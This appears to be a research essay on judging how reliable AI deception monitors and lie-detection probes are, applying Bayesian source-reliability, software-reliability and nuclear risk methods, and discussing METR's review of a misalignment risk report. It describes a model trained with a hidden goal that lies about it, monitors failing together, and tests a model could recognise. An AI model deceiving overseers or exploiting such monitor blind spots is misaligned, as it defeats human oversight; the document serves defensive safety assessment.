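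Hollinsworth and colleagues avoid some of these problems by labelling only *knowing falsehoods*, statements that the model believes to be false, whatever its motive. Their 163,016 training transcripts consist almost entirely of cases where the conversation itself, or common knowledge, shows that a statement is false. Claude Fable 5's check of the labels gave an estimated error rate of 0.74%. This figure measures how well the labels fit the definition, as judged by another AI model, but not how well the definition fits the deception that worries safety researchers. Smith and colleagues think that targeting knowing falsehoods is useful, but point out that roleplay and changed beliefs blur this category too.

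Hollinsworth and colleagues got better evidence from a harder test. They used two models that denied, in the same words, having a certain hidden goal. Researchers had trained the goal into only one of them, so only that model's denial was a lie. A probe told the two apart with an AUROC of 0.995. It could not have done so from the text, though the labels are correct only if the training did instill the goal.

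### Judging a monitor without an answer key

A deployed monitor may flag a conversation in which nobody can check whether the model was lying. Philosophers have studied the same problem with human witnesses. In their models, we revise our trust in a source according to how plausible its report is and whether other sources support it.

Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann assume that a source is either fully reliable, and so always right, or no better than a random device that says "yes" with probability *a* whatever the truth. Let *h* be the probability, before the report, that the claim is true, and *r* the probability that the source is reliable. After a "yes", the probability that the source is reliable becomes

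hr / (hr + a(1 − r))

A "yes" lowers trust in the source whenever *h* is smaller than *a*, because a broken source would then have been more likely than a sound one to return it. Suppose *h* = 0.3, *r* = 0.5 and *a* = 0.9, which could describe a monitor that, if broken, flags nearly everything. One flag lowers the probability that the monitor works from 50% to 25% and raises the probability of deception by the model from 30% to 48%.

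Erik Olsson's model allows partial reliability. It represents trust as a probability distribution over reliabilities from 0 to 1, where values below 0.5 describe a source that is wrong more often than right. Suppose an assessor starts with Beta(2, 1), which has a mean of 0.67, and is 80% sure that a conversation is honest. If the monitor flags the conversation as dishonest, the mean drops to 0.58. If the assessor knew the flag was wrong, the distribution would become Beta(2, 2) and the mean would drop to 0.50, so in this example an implausible flag lowers trust half as much as a known error.

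Both models let the assessor learn something from unlabelled verdicts, which are far more numerous than test cases. But the assessor now judges those verdicts by their own beliefs, so they will trust a monitor less after it catches the first real deception by a trusted model. A source can also gain trust by repeating a falsehood. Suppose an undecided assessor with the same Beta(2, 1) prior hears one falsehood twice from a source and updates after each report. They become 80% sure that it is true, and their trust in the source rises from 0.67 to 0.70 because the second report agrees with the belief they formed from the first.

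Agreement between separate monitors is better evidence, as long as they don't fail together. The table continues the Bovens and Hartmann example with a second monitor that flags the same conversation.

| | Probability of deception | Probability that the first monitor works |
|---|---|---|
| Before any flag | 30% | 50% |
| One flag | 48% | 25% |
| Two flags, unrelated monitors | 66% | 35% |
| Two flags, both monitors work or neither does | 49% | 27% |

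When the monitors are either both sound or both unsound, the second flag adds almost no evidence. An assessor who wrongly treated them as independent would put the probability of deception at 66% instead of 49%. Two probes trained on the same set of instructed lies could easily be sound or unsound together.

People seem to allow for dependence between sources when someone points it out. Madsen, Hahn and Pilditch (2018), in *Partial source dependence and reliability revision*, asked 100 people about economists who were certain that the stock market would crash within six months. The first forecast lowered trust in the economist who made it, and matching forecasts from two others restored some of it. When participants learned that all three had studied at the same school and used the same models, trust fell again. Someone first has to find out what AI monitors have in common, and developers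 don't always publish what they trained a monitor on.

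## How much does a method's record support a claim about one new instance?

A good record from similar tools is evidence that a new tool is reliable, but it is usually weaker evidence than a modest test of the new tool itself. A failure in a similar tool therefore matters most when nobody has tested the new one. Littlewood and Wright (1996), in *Reliability Prediction of a Software Product Using Testing Data from other Products*, reached the first conclusion for safety-critical software with the two-level model used here.

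Some software has to respond correctly to demands, such as a signal that a reactor must shut down, and an operator wants to know the chance that it will handle a long run of them without failing. In one analysis of this problem, the unit is a product running in a particular environment, so moving a program to a new environment creates a new instance, just as moving a probe does. Products count as "similar" if an assessor judges them exchangeable before seeing failure data.

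### What three similar products are worth

In the main example, three earlier products have each handled 10 million demands without a failure. The table gives the chance that a new product will handle its next 10 million demands without failing.

| Similar products | New product untested | New product has already survived 10 million |
|---|---|---|
| No data | 0.06 | 0.96 |
| Three survived | 0.75 | 0.99 |
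| Two survived, one failed once | 0.56 | 0.98 |

The top two rows are Littlewood and Wright's own results for one prior. They also asked how much one failure in an earlier product would "spoil things", but left that for later work. The bottom row shows the effect of such a failure, calculated with their model and the same prior.

The product's own record is stronger evidence than the records of three similar products combined. Once the new product has survived 10 million demands, the other three records reduce its estimated chance of failing in the next 10 million from about 4% to 1%. Littlewood and Wright call this kind of gain modest but useful, since evidence about earlier products is likely to cost the developer little or nothing.

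One failure among the three raises an untested product's chance of failing from 25% to 44%. For a product with its own clean record, the chance nearly doubles, as it does under the rule of succession, but only from 1.1% to 2.1%.

A short calculation reproduces all these figures. Littlewood and Wright give the products' failure probabilities a beta distribution with first parameter α. When α is close to zero, most products almost never fail, and the chance that a product survives N demands is then roughly N^(−α). If every α between 0 and 1 is equally likely beforehand, the average of N^(−α) is about 1/ln N, which is 0.06 for 10 million demands.

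Now suppose that k − 1 earlier products have survived N demands each. The chance that the next one does too is the probability that all *k* survive, divided by the probability that the first k − 1 do:

[1/(k ln N)] / [1/((k − 1) ln N)] = (k − 1)/k

N cancels, so the answer depends only on the number of products. With three survivors, it is 3/4. Littlewood and Wright noticed this value in their table and conjectured in a footnote that (k − 1)/k is the limit as N grows. The calculation shows why this limit holds for priors that treat all small values of α about equally. The rule of succession gives the same result for a prior with one imagined failure and no imagined successes.

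By this formula, about 23 similar products would each have to survive 10 million demands to support a new product as strongly as its own 10 million do. Running the earlier products for longer wouldn't help.

A single failure multiplies the weight on each value of α by α, because products fail more often when α is larger. The chance for the next product drops from 3/4 to (3/4)², or 0.56. If the failing product had failed 1,000 times instead of once, the chance would be 0.52, so in this model most of the drop comes from the product having failed at all.

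Littlewood and Wright also studied how to divide a fixed amount of testing between two earlier products, assuming each is either perfect or fails at a known rate. An even split gives the new product more support if the assessor thinks products are more likely than not to be perfect. If perfection seems rare, it can be better to test one product thoroughly. With the beta priors they used, and enough total testing for an imperfect product to fail about twice on average, an even split is better if the prior chance of perfection is above 27%, and testing only one product is better if it is below 12%.

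### When other instances teach nothing

Another of their priors fixed the distribution of failure probabilities almost exactly. Under this prior, the new product had an 87% chance of surviving 10 million demands, both before any data were seen and after three similar products had survived. The figure rose to 99.3% once the new product had survived 10 million demands itself.

Other products' records are evidence about a new product only because they change the assessor's beliefs about the family. An assessor who already knew the family's distribution wouldn't change the 87% whether a similar product succeeded or failed. So a developer who cites the clean records of similar probes as support for a new one must also count their failures against it.

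The opposite extreme is complete pooling, where the assessor is sure that all products share one unknown failure probability. Littlewood and Wright say a version of this belief has a "rather absurd interpretation". They suggest using their model to restrain experts' enthusiasm, and would be suspicious of any similarity argument for a stronger claim than the model supports.

### Good news that increases doubt

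Littlewood, Zhao and colleagues later applied the pessimistic priors described earlier to claims based on previous similar systems. One result shows how little an unbroken record can prove. An expert is 95% sure that at least 90% of the systems from a development process are perfect. The expert also states one belief about the share that are imperfect but would pass the tests anyway. After ten systems pass, the expert's doubt that at least 90% are perfect rises from 5% to 5.7%.

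The expert's statements are consistent with many priors, and the calculation uses the worst of them. Under that prior, the best explanation for ten passes is a process in which slightly fewer than 90% of systems are perfect and the rest are imperfect but reliable enough to pass. The passes are evidence against processes that make visibly bad systems, but not against this one. Deception probes could have the same problem if some of them pass every test their developer can devise and still miss certain lies.

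The expert has to state a little more to get useful results, including an upper limit on the share of imperfect systems that could pass. Zhao and colleagues imagine a plant operator and a regulator negotiating over these inputs. In their example, 50 earlier systems have passed. The operator starts with a 5% doubt and the regulator with 10%.

| Regulator's upper limit on imperfect systems that pass | Operator's doubt afterwards | Regulator's doubt afterwards |
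|---|---|---|
| 0.98% | 0.05% | 0.12% |
| 9.8% | 0.05% | 11% |

The operator's own limit is below 1% in both rows. The operator and the regulator agree closely in the first row, but in the second the same 50 passes make the regulator slightly more doubtful than before. They would do better to argue about that limit than about the final claim. For AI monitors, the limit depends on how likely the tests are to catch a bad instance.

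Zhao and colleagues find "similar" most convincing for a product line built by one team with the same tools, checks and pressures on budget and deadlines, because the remaining differences are accidents nobody could have recorded. A broad class, such as all software written to a certain standard, is harder to defend, because a little more effort would probably reveal systematic differences. By that test, "probes built by this team with this recipe on this model family" is a better reference group than "linear deception probes", though it contains fewer instances. Using a single probe in many comparable settings can provide more, since the model applies equally to one product in many environments.

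### One plant, one examiner

Nuclear engineers routinely combine evidence about a whole industry with evidence about one plant. *Data Specialization for Plant Specific Risk Studies* (Apostolakis, Kaplan and colleagues, 1980) built failure-rate distributions from the published literature, used them as priors, and updated them with a plant's own data. *Handbook of Parameter Estimation for Probabilistic Risk Assessment* (Atwood, LaChance and colleagues, 2003), written for the US nuclear regulator, covers both generic and plant-specific estimates. Swiss plants must combine their own raw data with generic reliability data, under a regulator's guideline quoted in Kernkraftwerk Leibstadt's *An Improved Bayesian Update Tool for Components Failure Rates* (2018).

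The industry prior can be wrong for a particular plant. O'Reilly's *Appendix B Generic Failure Data* repeats advice from the compilers of the American figures to check that the prior and the plant's data are consistent before combining them. The same check would work for a probe. Suppose a probe gets 10 of 50 cases right, and the method's record predicts a score that low in fewer than one in a thousand instances. The assessor should stop averaging the probe's score with the record and find out what is different about this probe.

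Most fingerprint examiners have no recorded errors of the most serious kind, which makes their individual error rates hard to estimate. *A Bayesian approach for the analysis of error rate studies* (Hendricks and Neumann, 2019) reanalysed a well-known American experiment in which 169 examiners judged pairs of prints. They made six false identifications in 5,543 presentations of prints from different people, a rate of 0.1%, and each saw about 33 such pairs on average. By the rule of three, an examiner who made no false identifications in 33 pairs could still have an error rate as high as 9%. The evidence that such an examiner's rate is much lower comes almost entirely from the other examiners' results.

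Hendricks and Neumann estimate an individual examiner's risk from the group's results and *all* of that examiner's decisions, including "inconclusive" and "no value". Examiners wrongly ruled out a true match 611 times but made only six false identifications, so the wrong exclusions provide far more information about individual habits. The answers depend on one another because examiners share test pairs and training, which makes an exact formula impractical. Hendricks and Neumann therefore simulate the whole experiment with many candidate sets of rates and keep the sets whose simulated results resemble the real ones. For the group as a whole, this gave similar estimates to the original analysis but much wider intervals.

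For a probe, the equivalent of these other decisions is the score it gives each case. Two probes may both get 50 of 50 cases right, one with every score far from the threshold and the other with a dozen scores only just on the correct side of it. The second is more likely to make mistakes soon, even though their counts of correct verdicts are the same.

### Testing the probe after a failure elsewhere

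A developer's safety case might rely on an eleventh probe, built by the method whose record of ten probes included one score of 55%. The beta distribution fitted to that record gives the new probe's reliability as Beta(3.95, 0.39), with a mean of 0.91. If the developer tests the probe on 50 new cases and it gets them all right, the distribution becomes Beta(53.95, 0.39), with a mean of 53.95/54.34, or about 0.99.

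| Cases run, all right | Mean reliability | Chance it is below 0.80 | Chance it is below 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.91 | 15% | 44% |
| 10 | 0.97 | 0.9% | 18% |
| 30 | 0.989 | under 0.01% | 4.5% |
| 50 | 0.993 | under 0.0001% | 1.3% |

After ten cases, the probe is unlikely to be very unreliable, but it takes about 30 cases to reduce the probability that its reliability is below 0.95 to less than 5%.

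After 50 cases, the record of the other instances hardly affects the estimate for the new probe. Ignoring that record and starting from a uniform prior gives a mean of 51/52, or 0.98. The maximum-likelihood fit to the same ten scores, which implied less variation, also gives 0.98. The 50 cases have nearly eliminated the considerable difference that the choice of model made before the probe was tested.

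All this assumes that the 50 cases are representative of the deployed model's behaviour and that there is no shared flaw they can't reveal. If the assessor gives a 10% chance to such a flaw, and it would reduce the probe to 50% accuracy in real use, its mean estimated reliability is only 0.94 after 50 correct verdicts. That mean can't rise above 0.95, however many more cases the developer adds.

The cases must also be independent. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, examined an assessor who slightly doubts this. Their model has one number for how often the software fails and a second for how likely one failure is to follow another. At the extreme, the first result determines all the rest, so software that fails on more than one demand in 10,000 could still have a chance of almost 0.9999 of passing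 every test, whether there are ten tests or ten million.

They gave this kind of clustering a 5% prior probability and used the most pessimistic prior consistent with that probability. As failure-free tests accumulated, confidence that the software met its target rose at first, then fell towards zero. Allowing for the opposite possibility, that successes and failures alternate more than chance would suggest, made no visible difference.

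The same doubt applies to the probe in a simple form. Suppose there is a 5% chance that the test cases are all one case reworded, so that getting one right guarantees getting the rest right.

| Cases run, all right | Chance the cases are really one | Chance reliability is below 0.80 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 7% | 1.7% |
| 50 | 12% | 1.3% |
| 1,000 | 30% | 3.3% |

A perfect score on 1,000 cases would be surprising if the cases were all different, so it is partly evidence that they weren't. The developer would learn more from 50 cases written by another team than from another 950 built on the same template.

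### The mean or the chance of a bad instance?

The mean failure probability can be a poor guide to one instance's safety, as two of Littlewood and Wright's priors show. One prior gives an average failure probability of about one in 1,000 demands and an 87% chance that a new product survives 10 million demands. The other gives a lower average, about one in 2,000, but only an 18% chance of survival. Under the first prior, nearly all products are close to perfect and a few are very unreliable. Under the second, small but real failure rates are common, and 10 million demands will usually expose them.

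Probes can differ in the same way. The untested eleventh probe's accuracy has a mean of 0.91 and a 15% chance of being below 0.80. If the probe got 45 of 50 cases right, the mean would fall slightly to 0.90, but the chance of being below 0.80 would fall to 1.7%. Someone judging by the mean alone would rate the probe higher before this test than after it.

The mean reliability is the right quantity for a developer who cares about the total number of wrong verdicts. A safety case that depends on one probe usually needs the tail probability, which is the chance that the probe's reliability falls below a set minimum, because a single bad instance can defeat the argument. The developer should then state that minimum and the largest acceptable chance of falling below it. I'd use the tail probability for most safety cases and report the mean beside it.

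Suppose the minimum is 0.80 and the acceptable chance is 5%. With the fitted prior and a test of 50 cases, the rule becomes a simple count:

| Right out of 50 | Chance reliability is below 0.80 | Action |
|---|---|---|
| 44 or more | 4.3% or less | Keep relying on the probe |
| 40 to 43 | 9% or more | Run more cases |
| 39 or fewer | Mean is itself below 0.80 | Drop it, or repair and retest |

Demanding a perfect score would be wasteful, because only about 35% of new instances would achieve one, and even a probe with a true reliability of 0.98 would fall short nearly two times in three. If misses and false alarms are not equally serious, the developer needs to count them separately and set a minimum for each.

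The developer should also choose the numbers before running the test. Otherwise they may be tempted to lower the minimum for a probe that just missed it, or to keep running cases until the result looks good.

### When to retest, downgrade or drop the evidence

The value of a new test depends on what the developer would do without it. Suppose that relying on a probe below 0.80 would cost 100 units, and replacing the probe with human review would cost 10. With a 15% chance that the probe is bad, relying on it untested would cost 15 on average, so the developer would choose review. A test that reliably identified bad probes would reduce the average cost from 10 to 1.5, because the developer would need review only 15% of the time, so the test is worth up to 8.5 units. The same test would have been worth almost nothing before the failure, when nine good scores made a bad probe seem very unlikely.

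The most practical effect of a method's failure elsewhere is often to make testing one's own instance worth the effort. Such a failure doesn't usually justify abandoning an instance that has already passed a good test in the right setting.

When no suitable test is possible in time, the developer can make a weaker claim from the evidence. In the safety case, for example, a probe flagged no deception in a million conversations. By the rule of three, the rate of lies that the probe would catch is below about three per million. The upper limit on the rate of all lies is that figure divided by the probe's detection rate.

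| Detection rate | Upper limit on lies per million conversations |
|---|---|
| 95% | 3.2 |
| 50% | 6 |
| 2% | 150 |

Cutting the detection rate from 95% to 50% only about doubles the limit, so the evidence is still useful if the probe is much less reliable than believed. The evidence becomes very weak if the detection rate is near zero, and the lack of alarms in a million conversations is a reason to suspect that it is, because it means the probe gives at most about three false alarms per million honest conversations. That requires a very strict threshold. If honest and deceptive scores followed the two bell curves used earlier, a probe with an AUROC of 0.96 would catch only about 2% of lies at that threshold. Real scores may not follow those curves so far from the middle. The developer therefore has to measure the detection rate on known lies, at the threshold in use, before relying on the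 lack of alarms.

These limits also assume that the probe is equally likely to catch every lie. If it misses one kind completely, a million conversations in which it flags nothing provide no limit on that kind, and the developer should drop the evidence from that part of the safety case. The same applies if nobody can build a test that the model wouldn't recognise, because a new pass would mean as little as the old ones.

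A conclusion can still hold after one piece of evidence for it is dropped. In October 2026 METR, an independent group that evaluates AI systems, published a review of the section on misalignment in Anthropic's *Risk Report*. Anthropic had concluded that, as of July 2026, the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models was low. METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right, chiefly because the models were not yet capable enough, rather than because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. But METR called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

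METR also doubted that Anthropic's methods would reveal a higher risk if there were one. This doubt concerns the methods' detection rate, and it can be serious even if every individual result is accurate. Suppose an assessor starts with a 10% chance that the risk is high. If the methods would reveal a high risk 90% of the time, a reassuring report reduces that chance to about 1%. If they would reveal it only 30% of the time, the chance falls only to about 7%. These numbers are invented, and METR gave no detection rate, but the example shows why a reassuring result alone can't establish that the risk is low.

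Some of METR's doubt came from examples that Anthropic left out of the public version. These examples led METR to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the published evidence implied. An outside assessor who pooled only the public results would have started from too favourable a record.

The argument from limited capability doesn't depend on the monitors, so it can support the conclusion while their reliability is in doubt. But a developer has to make it again for each stronger model, and it weakens as capabilities grow. A developer who relies on it needs to test the monitors on the new model before the argument becomes too weak to support the conclusion.
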